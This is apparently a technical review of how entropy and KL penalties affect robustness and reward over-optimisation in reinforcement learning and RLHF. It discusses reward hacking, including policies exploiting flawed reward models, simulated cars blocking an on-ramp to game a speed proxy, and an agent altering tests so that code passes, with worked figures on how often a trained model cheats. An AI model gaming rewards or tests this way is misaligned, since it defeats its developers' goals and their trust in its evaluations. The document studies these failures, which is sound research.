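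However, the penalty probably does not produce this gain by hedging. The tests used the same error limits for every state and action, so the penalty lowers the reward by the same amount for every action in a batch of experience. In the pole task, the agent earns a fixed reward per step until the pole falls, and in the other two it loses a fixed amount of reward per step until it reaches the goal. Subtracting a small constant from these rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. In the grid without random moves, the shortest safe path also remains the best, as long as the goal is still worth reaching.

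The benefit must therefore come from the way the agents learned. In the valley task, the penalised agent also did better than the others before anything changed, so its advantage under altered gravity may partly reflect better training. A better test of the theory would set larger error limits for the transitions the designer trusts least, because the penalty would then change which policy is best.

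### Noisy observations

An agent's sensors can also be less accurate in use than they were in training. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on two chaotic systems, the Lorenz equations and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. They trained every agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. For each system, they trained ten agents at each of five entropy weights with perfect observations, then added random noise to the agents' observations.

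In the Lorenz system, agents with larger entropy weights lost less performance to the noise. In the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, moderate weights also reduced this loss, but the largest weights made the agents more sensitive to noise again.

The measure was the rise in cost due to noise, divided by the cost without noise. This ratio can favour a poor controller. If noise raises one agent's cost from 10 to 15 and another's from 20 to 26, the second looks more robust because its cost rises by 30% rather than 50%, but the first has the lower cost with and without noise.

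In these experiments the entropy weight fell steadily to zero over the first quarter of training. After that, all the agents optimised the same unregularised objective. The duality between penalties and adversaries describes the objective an agent optimises, so it cannot explain a difference between agents that finish training on the same objective.

Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues suggest that early randomness leads training to a different kind of solution. The more robust agents tended to have networks with smaller weights, which limits how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. Their policies also tended to be less sensitive to small changes in the network's parameters. In this account, the entropy bonus works somewhat like a penalty on a predictor's weights, but the evidence is correlational. Training with a weight penalty and no entropy bonus would help show whether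 smaller weights cause the robustness.

### Altered rewards

The reward theorems are exact, and Eysenbach and Levine tested them on four simulated control tasks, with five training runs each. SAC and an ordinary algorithm both earned high rewards in the original tasks, but only SAC did well under the worst-case reward.

This result is nearly true by definition. The average worst-case reward is the expected reward plus the policy's entropy, the same two quantities that SAC learns to maximise. The experiment confirms that SAC optimises its objective, but it doesn't show whether the agent can cope with a mistake a designer might make.

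Liu and colleagues used more realistic changes. In their walking and running tasks, the original reward favours forward movement. During training, they added random shifts that could also reward moving backwards, then measured performance under the original reward. They compared PPO with an ordinary entropy or KL penalty against a version that first removes potential-based shaping from the reward.

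Removing the shaping term helped, but neither version performed well with large shifts. On a two-legged walking task with an entropy bonus, the version with the shaping term averaged 2,862 when trained on the correct reward and −260 when trained with large shifts. The version without it averaged 3,386 and −188. Adding the term back in four equal steps lowered the average under large shifts each time, until it was again −260. This suggests that the shaping term caused the difference between the versions, although in theory removing it adds no protection. The version without the term also learned better when the reward was correct, which fits the view that its advantage comes from easier training.

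Every agent in the comparison had a penalty, so the experiment can't show how much worse an unregularised agent would have done. It shows that a penalised agent can fail badly when the reward error is large. Returns also fell sharply for both versions in the running task, but fell less in the hopping, humanoid and reaching tasks. The reaching task used a different test, in which the target moved after training.

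Jiralerspong and colleagues tested their method on designing DNA and protein sequences, using a neural network's predictions as the proxy reward. The goal is to produce a varied set of candidates, because some high scores will be mistakes. They compared their method with PPO, SAC and generative flow networks, which sample designs with probability proportional to the exponential of the score.

Over 15 training runs per method, the new method matched or beat the others in all three design tasks. The largest gap was for a fluorescent protein 237 amino acids long, where the new method's best setting averaged 2.95 across its distinct top candidates, compared with 1.90 for generative flow networks and 0.66 for PPO.

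But these scores came from the same network that guided the search. If the network overrates a sequence, finding it improves a method's result in this comparison, even if the sequence would fail in the laboratory. So the experiment shows that the method finds high-scoring candidates, but not whether it protects against proxy error.

The best-performing penalty also fits poorly with the robust interpretation. A parameter q moves the penalty from plain entropy (q = 0) to a KL penalty (q = 1). In the researchers' illustration, the uncertainty set contains the proxy reward at q = 1 but not at any intermediate value. Of the five values they tried for the fluorescent protein, q = 0.25 did best and q = 1 did worst.

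One of their smaller tasks would allow a direct test, because it uses DNA sequences of length 8 and laboratory measurements exist for all 65,536 of them. One could train a proxy on a small share of the measurements, optimise it with each method, and score the results with the measured values.

### When randomness is too expensive

The strongest evidence against entropy regularisation comes from *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025). Over five training runs each, SAC did worse than PPO on three tasks that need precise control: keeping a fast wheeled vehicle on a path, flying a quadrotor along a track by setting the speed of each rotor, and making a four-legged robot walk.

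SAC quickly learned to fly with a simplified model of the quadrotor. With a more realistic model, SAC always failed and PPO succeeded. These tests did not change the environment after training, but they still matter for robustness because an agent must be able to fly in calm air before it can be robust to wind.

A small example from the paper shows how the entropy bonus can cause such failures. The agent first chooses between two states. In the good state, one-tenth of the actions earn 1 and the rest lose 20. In the bad state, every action loses 1. The best plan is to enter the good state and take only actions that earn 1. The table gives each state's value under a KL penalty towards uniform actions, which yields the same policy as an entropy bonus. It leaves out the small effect of discounting.

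| τ | Value of the good state | Value of the bad state | Chance of choosing the good state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | −1 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | −0.15 | −1 | 85% |
| 1 | −1.30 | −1 | 42% |
| 2 | −3.61 | −1 | 21% |

The agent knows which actions earn 1, and in the good state it would almost always choose one of them. It would then take those actions ten times as often as the uniform reference does, which incurs a penalty of τ·log 10, or 2.30 at τ = 1. The bad state carries no such penalty because the agent can act at random there. When Zhang and colleagues trained SAC on the example with τ = 1, its choices centred on the bad state, while PPO learned to enter the good one.

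Under the adversarial interpretation, this behaviour is the intended hedge. At τ = 1, the adversary can lower the reward for the precise actions from 1 to −1.30, which is worse than a guaranteed −1. Avoiding the good state would be sensible if the reward for those actions were that unreliable. In the quadrotor task, however, the reward is correct, so the agent gives up the whole task to guard against a nonexistent error.

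Zhang and colleagues prove that one can insert states like these into any decision problem with continuous actions. These states don't change the best unregularised policy, but they can make the best entropy-regularised policy as bad as the worst policy in the original problem. More training does not help, because the problem lies in the objective. Reducing the penalty weight τ does help in a given problem. In the example above, the agent favours the good state whenever τ is below 0.87.

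A weakness of Zhang and colleagues' main comparison is that SAC and PPO differ in more than entropy. For example, PPO learns only from recent experience and limits each update. They therefore examined the values SAC had learned for critical moments. When the vehicle was about to leave its path, the values that included future entropy favoured driving further off it. Values they estimated from the same experience without the entropy terms favoured braking and steering back, as PPO did.

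They then modified SAC to use the second set of values wherever the two differed greatly. The modified agent mostly corrected the errors in both the vehicle and quadrotor tasks. Because the rest of the algorithm stayed the same, this result is better evidence that entropy caused the failures. They do not offer the modification as a practical method, because reliably comparing the two sets of values becomes unrealistic when there are many possible actions.

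SAC did much better than PPO on three tasks in the same study. In one, the agent had to reach a goal behind a wall, and PPO got stuck. In another, a one-legged robot learned to hop by leaning forwards, a risky move that looked poor at that stage of training but led to faster hopping later. An entropy bonus seems to help when an agent has to discover a better strategy and to hurt when success depends on a narrow range of actions at critical moments.

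### Are the tested changes in the proven sets?

Most of the tests in these papers do not meet the conditions of the theorems, and few of the papers check whether they do. Eysenbach and Levine's set of dynamics excludes any change that makes a possible transition impossible. The physics simulators in their experiments are deterministic, so each action in a given state leads to exactly one next state. Any change that moves that next state, even slightly, makes the original transition impossible. The heavier robots, the displaced puck and the shifted hole are therefore all outside the set.

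The walls that Ashlag and colleagues added are also outside their set. The moved goal is a change of reward, which their exact theorem covers, but the guarantee can be too weak to be useful. Suppose an agent spreads its visits evenly over 15 of 64 squares, including the goal, and the reward of 1 then moves to another square. The guaranteed reward is negative at every penalty weight, and since no square has a negative reward, any agent would meet this guarantee.

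In a small experiment by Eysenbach and Levine, an agent had to choose among five options without knowing which of five reward functions was correct. They searched for a single training reward whose uncertainty set included all five functions, then applied entropy regularisation to it. Averaged over ten such problems, the resulting policy achieved 91% of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 60% for choosing at random and 56% for choosing the option with the highest minimum reward.

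That method needs a list of the possible rewards, and the agent makes only one choice. Still, it uses the theorem in the right direction, starting with the errors the designer fears and deriving the objective from them. In the larger experiments, the researchers chose a penalty for other reasons and then tested whatever change was convenient.

A test outside the set covered by the theorem can still show that a method works, but the theorem neither predicts nor explains that success.

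### Simpler explanations

Variety in behaviour may explain much of the benefit, without any need for an adversary. Suppose ten routes lead to a goal and an obstacle blocks one of them. If the tester blocks a route at random, an agent that always uses the same route fails in one environment out of ten. An agent that picks a route at random on each attempt also fails a tenth of the time, so variety has no advantage on average. If the tester instead blocks the route the first agent uses, that agent always fails, while the second still fails only a tenth of the time.

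The puck tests are of the second kind, because the blocks stood near the direct line to the goal. They test the worst case fairly, but provide less evidence about a robot that meets obstacles in arbitrary places.

The walls in the grid appeared at random, so this cannot be the whole explanation there. Randomness may also keep an agent from getting stuck. An agent without memory that always makes the same move in the same square will push against a new wall until time runs out. If it chooses another action one time in ten, it tries something else after ten steps on average. This would explain why a simple action bonus worked well against scattered obstacles. A long wall requires a longer detour, and an agent that has practised in many parts of the grid is more likely to have learned a route from wherever it ends up.

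Researchers could separate these explanations with fairly small experiments. They could train several unregularised agents on different routes and pick one at random for each attempt, which gives variety without a penalty. They could also turn off a regularised agent's randomness during the test. If it still did well, the benefit would come from what it learned in training. If it did no better than an unregularised agent, the benefit would come from acting at random, and researchers could add that randomness after training without changing the objective.

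## Does the KL penalty stop language models from exploiting a flawed reward?

A KL penalty limits how far a language model can exploit a flawed reward, but it does not remove the incentive to do so. In the best-known experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors, or if it makes moderate errors mostly on bad answers. Several newer methods do somewhat better in tests, but some of those tests tuned the methods using the true reward, which a developer would not have.

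### Training on a learned reward

Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers, and this model becomes the reference policy. It then writes pairs of answers, and people pick the better one of each pair. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that people prefer the higher-scoring answer more often when the difference in score is larger. Under the usual formula, they prefer it 73% of the time when the difference is 1. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximise the score minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference.

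If we treat a whole answer as a single action, a KL divergence of 10 means that the trained model's answers are typically about 22,000 times as likely under that model as under the reference.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as a regime in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward. In a milder failure, which is also common, the true reward keeps rising but by less than the proxy does.

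### Where the two scores part

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead. They treated its scores as the true reward and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models on 90% of these labels and used them as proxies.

As the language model moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the true score after reinforcement learning followed

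d·(a − b·log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. For illustration, take a = 1 and b = 0.4. The true score is 1.5 at a KL of 5, peaks at 1.8 at a KL of 20, and is back to zero at a KL of 148. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their true scores peaked later and higher.

The researchers also tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With this method, the true score followed d·(a − b·d). They chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

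Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. In runs with penalties of different weights, the true score depended only on how far the model had moved from the reference. The penalty made the model settle at a smaller distance, much as stopping training early would. It also raised the proxy score at any given distance without measurably raising the true score. The higher proxy score fits the theory, because the exponential policy has the highest proxy reward of all policies at its distance from the reference. In this experiment, the extra proxy reward seems to have come from error in the proxy.

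Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits each update, so even the runs without a KL penalty were somewhat constrained. Stopping early helps if the developer knows when to stop, but the developer sees only the proxy score, which doesn't show when the true reward peaks.

Better reward models helped more than the KL penalty did. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and beyond that more data improved the true score. A larger language model gained less from the training than a smaller one, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL distance from the starting model.

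The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the fact that the optimal policy satisfies r(a) = τ·log(π(a)/π0(a)) plus a constant. It treats the right-hand side as the reward and fits the language model directly to people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits such methods. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the logarithm may have no special significance. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not solve the problem.

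### Rare, enormous errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue that whether a KL penalty can work at all depends on the tail of the error distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Financial returns are an example, whereas the normal distribution has light tails.

Suppose that under the reference, the proxy error exceeds t with probability 1/t², for any t above 1. A new policy gives the answers beyond some large t a total probability of 10/t and leaves everything else in proportion. The error of these answers averages 2t, so they add about 20 to the average proxy reward whatever t is. But the KL divergence shrinks as t grows:

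| t | Probability under the reference | Probability under the new policy | Added proxy reward | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 20 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 0.00015 | 100 |

Even with a penalty weight of τ = 100, the policy in the second row loses only 0.015 to the penalty and gains 20 in the flawed reward. Its true reward is about the same as the reference's, because 99,999 of its 100,000 answers are ordinary.

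Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed, for any target and any KL limit, however small, some policy stays within the limit and has an average reward above the target. The result carries over to language models because adding a given word to a text always produces the same longer text, and the reward depends only on the finished text. One can raise the probability of all answers with very high rewards by the same factor, then work out the word-by-word probabilities that produce this distribution. If the true reward is light-tailed and only the error is heavy-tailed, the proxy reward can go to infinity while the true reward ends up no higher than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

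With light tails, a limit on the KL divergence caps the average reward, and the cap falls to the reference's average as the limit goes to zero. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.08 can raise the average error by at most 0.4, and a divergence of 0.00015 can raise it by at most 0.017.

The theorem proves that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. The second row of the table depends on answers that the reference model gives once in a trillion attempts, so an ordinary training run would almost never sample one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence would both grow during training. Still, a small KL divergence doesn't prove that a model isn't exploiting the flawed reward.

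### Moderate errors on the wrong answers

By contrast, another of their theorems shows that lowering τ raises the average true reward without limit if error and true reward are independent, both are light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit.

Independence matters because the policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(proxy/τ), which equals exp(true reward/τ) times exp(error/τ). When true reward and error are independent, the second factor favours neither good nor bad answers. The true reward is then exactly what the agent would get by optimising the true reward directly at the same τ, provided the tails are thinner than every exponential, as the normal distribution's are. The error uses up some of the KL divergence, but it never makes the true reward fall. If true reward and error are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 8 raises the true reward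 by 2.8, compared with 4 for a perfect proxy.

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues it did fall, so at least one of the assumptions must have failed there. Kwa and colleagues suspect independence, and they show how little it takes to break the theorem. Let the true reward be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact except when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The proxy is therefore right on average at every level of quality. Suppose an agent keeps only answers whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the answers it keeps approaches 1 and stays there. (The published limit is 0, but the answers that pass cluster at the top of the noisy range.)

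Moving the noise to worse answers reproduces the rise and fall. If the proxy is noisy only where the true reward lies between −2 and −1, the averages are:

| Threshold on the proxy score | Average true reward of the answers kept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0.53 |
| 4 | −0.97 |

Most answers that pass a threshold of 2 are good. At a threshold of 4, good answers are so rare that most answers that pass are bad ones the proxy happens to overrate. This does not require a heavy tail, and checking the proxy's average error at each level of quality would reveal no problem.

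Kwa and colleagues also examined the tails of the scores from two open reward models. One model has 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, has 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random words, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts that a chat model had written. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on the chat model's texts. Starling's scores on random words were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

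Since random samples rarely include extreme scores, they then searched for word sequences that Starling scores too highly. The highest-scoring sequence they found was only 1.9 above the chat model's average, and the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A model that wrote this sequence 1% of the time, and otherwise behaved like the chat model, would raise the average score by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13 from the chat model.

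This is fairly good evidence that those two models do not have the catastrophic kind of error. It is weaker evidence about other models, because a better search might find worse errors, and the proxy's scores are only indirect evidence of how the error is distributed. A developer can also rule out heavy tails by bounding the reward. That suits a chatbot better than a trading agent. Trading gains and losses really are heavy-tailed, and an agent trained on a bounded reward would learn to ignore the largest ones.

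### Why chi-squared tracks the error better

In the table of rare errors, the chi-squared divergence stays at about 100 in both rows, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. As explained earlier, a limit on chi-squared bounds how much a policy can raise the average error whenever the error has finite variance. If the chance of the error exceeding t were 1/t³, the variance would be 0.75, and a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 1 could raise the average error by at most 0.87. A KL limit would still give no protection. With 1/t², the variance is infinite, so a chi-squared limit gives no absolute cap either.

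*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) uses the same chi-squared divergence to bound a reward model's average error on the trained model's answers. That error is at most √(1 + χ²) times the reward model's root-mean-square error on the answers it learned from. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the error in training is 0.1, the bound is 0.33 at a divergence of 9.8. At a divergence of 99 the bound reaches 1, which is uninformative because no error can be larger than 1.

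The divergence in this bound covers both the prompts and the answers. A penalty on the policy can keep the answers close to the reference policy's, but it can't stop the prompts from changing when users ask new kinds of question.

The bound also includes an error from estimating the penalty. Software estimates the KL divergence from the log-ratios of sampled answers, and many programs clip extreme values to keep training stable. If the clip is at 5, an answer that has become e¹² times as likely is counted as only e⁵ times as likely. The penalty therefore understates the largest changes the most, and collecting more samples does not correct this. Tang and colleagues recommend clipping less as the number of samples grows. For an evaluation with 1,000 prompts, four answers to each and 95% confidence, their formula clips the largest 14% of log-ratios. With 100,000 prompts, it clips only 1.4%.

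### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

A designer rarely knows the variance of the proxy error, but may have some idea of how well the proxy tracks the true reward in ordinary conditions. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy.

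Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. Moving to a new policy can raise the average remainder by at most √χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancies. Rearranging gives their theorem:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r)·(gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)·χ²))

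When r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a policy that raises the proxy by 1 standard deviation raises the true reward by at least 0.5. If it raises the proxy by only 0.5, the lower bound on the true reward's gain is −0.125, so the policy might be worse than the reference. No policy can raise the proxy by more than √χ², and the guarantee is useful only for policies that achieve more than a fraction √(1 − r²) of that maximum, which is 60% here.

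The theorem suggests penalising √χ² with a weight of √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. It does not guarantee that any policy will beat the reference, and setting the weight requires a good estimate of r. A small sample can give a poor estimate because it can easily miss the rare overrated actions that do the most harm.

They tested the idea in five settings where optimising the proxy backfires. In a traffic simulation, for example, the proxy was average speed, so the self-driving cars learned to block a motorway on-ramp. This kept traffic on the motorway moving fast but left the cars on the ramp waiting forever. In another setting, a controller gave insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, at the best penalty weight for each method.

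| Method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Insulin (thousands) | Language model | Tomato-watering grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on state-action occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
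| Chi-squared on state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

Training the language model on the proxy reward lowered its true reward from 16.37 to 9.16 without a penalty, but raised it slightly, by 0.44, with the ordinary KL penalty. The chi-squared penalty added another 0.13, which is less than the spread of the KL results across runs.

In the insulin task, whether the penalty applied to actions or occupancy mattered much more than the choice of divergence. A slightly smaller dose at every step looks harmless if you compare only actions, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy reflects this change because it compares the states the patient ends up in. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer, but they differ for the now-common agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

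For each method, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, which a designer could not do. Their plots suggest that chi-squared and occupancy penalties also work over a wider range of weights, which may be the more useful advantage in practice. Occupancy penalties are harder to apply because an extra network must estimate the divergence during training. A follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), applies robust optimisation to proxies with a given correlation.

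### Chi-squared in preference optimisation

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) add a chi-squared penalty to DPO with a one-line change, replacing log(π/π0) with π/π0 + log(π/π0). This corresponds to a penalty of τ·KL plus τ/2 times the chi-squared divergence. The chi-squared term protects against a flawed reward, while the KL term keeps every action's probability above zero, which the derivation requires.

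The combined penalty limits how far the probability of any answer can rise more tightly than the KL penalty alone. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and τ = 0.1, an answer can become up to about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference model with the KL penalty, and up to roughly 11 times as likely with the combined penalty.

Their example has four answers. Half of the time, the reference policy gives a safe answer worth 0.5. It gives two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, with probability 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparisons in the data. The rest of the time, it gives a common answer worth 0. There is a fair chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, so the learned reward may swap their values.

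Suppose this happens with n = 1,000. At τ = 0.05, the KL-regularised policy gives the worthless rare answer 96% of the time and earns 0.02. With the combined penalty at the same τ, the policy gives that answer 0.5% of the time and earns 0.497. This comparison somewhat favours the combined penalty, because τ = 0.05 is a bad choice for KL. At its best weight, about 0.145, the KL-regularised policy earns 0.47. The advantage of the combined penalty is that it remains safe at small values of τ where KL alone fails.

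Huang and colleagues prove that their method can compete with any policy that the data cover well. Its shortfall from such a policy is at most proportional to √((1 + χ²)/n), where χ² is that policy's divergence from the reference. The constant of proportionality grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the best τ depends on quantities that nobody knows in advance. The proof assumes that people's choices follow the standard formula and that the model can represent the right policy. DPO has no such guarantee, and its shortfall can depend on how well the data cover every policy it might have chosen.

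### Pessimism about the reward model

The methods described so far restrain the policy. A developer can instead lower the reward wherever the reward model's estimates are uncertain, for example by training several reward models and checking where their scores differ.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive such a reward by letting the KL-penalised adversary of robust control alter the distribution of each answer's plausible scores R. With τ in place of θ, the reward is

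−τ·log E[exp(−R/τ)]

If the scores are normally distributed, this is exactly the mean minus variance/(2τ). Three common ways of combining reward models are special cases. Averaging the scores corresponds to a very large τ, taking the lowest score corresponds to a very small τ, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean is exact for normal scores.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 2, and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the variance 1.44.

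| τ | Exact pessimistic reward | Mean minus variance/(2τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −5.80 |

In the last row, the variance formula gives a reward far below the lowest score from any model. The formula is safe only when τ is large compared with the disagreement between models. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small groups of models, because the higher moments are hard to estimate. With five models, even the estimate of the variance is typically off by about 71%.

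For simplicity, the paper uses the same τ for the penalty on the policy and the penalty on the adversary, though it notes that the two need not be equal. There is good reason to separate them, because a developer who distrusts the reward model might raise τ to hold the policy closer to the reference, and with a shared τ this would also make the reward less pessimistic. Another derivation in the paper, which treats the policy as a Bayesian inference, gives uncertain answers a bonus of variance/(2τ) instead of a penalty. So KL regularisation favours caution about the reward only when an adversary is deliberately added.

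Disagreement between reward models is also an imperfect sign of error. Models trained on the same comparisons can share a mistake, and the variance is then small even though they are wrong.

Distributionally robust preference training instead has an adversary reweight or slightly change the comparisons that people made, and fits the model to the worst case. This could help if one group of users supplied a tenth of the comparisons but will ask half of the questions. But reweighting adds no information about answers that nobody compared, and over-optimisation leads the model towards those answers.

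### Hedging against regret

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue that keeping the policy near a reference limits the damage from a faulty objective, but leaves that objective in place and also suppresses real improvements. They prefer to change the objective.

Wang and colleagues let an adversary change the scores of the possible answers to a prompt by a total of δ. If an agent maximises its worst-case reward, the adversary lowers the score of the agent's most likely answer by δ, so the agent loses δ times that answer's probability. This penalty is the same whether the most likely answer has the best score or the worst. Wang and colleagues therefore minimise the worst-case regret, which is the gap between the agent's reward and the best reward it could have had under the same altered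 scores.

Suppose three answers have scores of 1, 0.8 and 0, and δ = 1. The policy with the best worst-case reward is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The policy with the smallest worst-case regret is (0.6, 0.4, 0), which uses the same two answers but gives the higher-scoring one more probability. If the proxy ranks the answers correctly, even on the wrong scale, the regret rule provably earns at least as much true reward as the worst-case rule. This is only a weak reason to prefer the regret rule, because with a correct ranking, always giving the top answer would be better still.

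In practice, the method adds a reward bonus for high-scoring answers that the model rarely gives. It has no KL penalty and uses the KL divergence from the starting model only to set δ, so the agent hedges more as it moves further from that model.

The experiment used a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and five training runs per method. As in the study by Gao and colleagues, a stronger reward model served as the ground truth, and the proxy agreed with it on 85.7% of pairs. GRPO is a method related to PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt.

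| Method | Highest true reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Average minus a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |

The regret method did best, but its proxy reward still exceeded its true reward by 1.10, compared with 1.15 for PPO, so most of the error remained. Pessimism over several reward models did worse than plain PPO, although earlier studies had found that it helps. The figures are also peak values, which can be found only by using the true reward, and Wang and colleagues tuned their settings with the stronger reward model. No method in the comparison had an explicit KL penalty, so the experiment does not show whether hedging against regret works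 better than a KL penalty.

### Training without the penalty

When a program can check the answers, many developers now leave out the KL penalty. Yu and colleagues did so in *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for training models on mathematics that rewards correct final answers and uses no learned reward model. They argued that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Zichen Liu and colleagues argued instead that the penalty exists to keep a model where its reward model is accurate, and a rule that checks answers does not become less accurate as the model drifts. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computing time needed for the reference model.

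The argument holds to the extent that the checker is correct. A reward of 0 or 1 also rules out heavy-tailed errors, since no error can exceed 1. But a checker is still a proxy, because code can pass every test and be wrong, and an agent with access to the tests may be able to change them.

The closed form of the optimal policy suggests that a KL penalty would be a poor defence against such cheating. If an honest solution and a cheat both receive a reward of 1, the policy multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, exp(1/τ), so their ratio is the same as in the reference at every τ. Suppose the reference solves a problem honestly 10% of the time and cheats 0.1% of the time. At τ = 0.1, the trained model solves it honestly 99% of the time and cheats 1%. On a harder problem, which the reference solves honestly once in 100,000 attempts and still cheats on 0.1% of the time, the trained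 model cheats 95% of the time. Raising τ to 1 cuts the cheating to 0.3%, but the model then fails the problem 99.7% of the time.

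## What if the reference distribution is a poor one?

A poor reference weakens every guarantee described so far, and a KL penalty cannot correct it, as the cheating example showed. The reference may be too narrow to include the best action, or too uncertain to rule out terrible ones. Developers sometimes replace the reference during training, which lets the model improve further, but each replacement weakens the original guarantee.

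### Actions the reference rarely takes

An agent with a KL penalty can never take an action outside the support of its reference, meaning the actions to which the reference gives a positive probability. Inside the support, overrating even a very rare action by a fairly small amount can make it dominate the agent's choices, because the error needed grows only with the logarithm of the action's rarity. That error is 13.8τ for an action with a reference probability of one in a million and 27.6τ for one in a trillion.

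The penalty is the same whether people avoid an action because it is dangerous or because nobody has thought of it. A language model gives almost every text a positive probability, so using one as the reference rules out almost nothing.

The reference also affects which reward errors the guarantee covers. In the adversary's limit, Σ π0(a)·exp(Δr(a)/τ) ≤ 1, reducing an action's reward counts more towards the limit if the reference takes that action often. The table uses the two earlier actions, with proxy rewards 1.1 and 0.8, at τ = 1.

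| Reference | Largest fall in the first reward | Rise needed in the second if the first falls by 0.5 | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9) | 2.30 | 0.07 | 0.834 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 1.05 | 0.961 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.11 | no rise is enough | 1.074 |

Brekelmans and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically. The nearly straight boundary of the set at large τ has slope −π0(a₁)/π0(a₂). With the reference (0.9, 0.1), a small fall in the first reward must therefore come with a rise nine times as large in the second.

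This shape is sensible if people have tested the actions the reference usually takes and know how good they are, but it is wrong if the reference often takes an action that the proxy overrates. The last row has the highest guaranteed reward only because its set leaves out most errors in the reward for the favoured action.

### An imitation can allow what the person never would

Developers usually want an agent to behave like people they trust, but they can only penalise it for departing from a model that imitates those people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that relying on an imitation can make the penalty ineffective.

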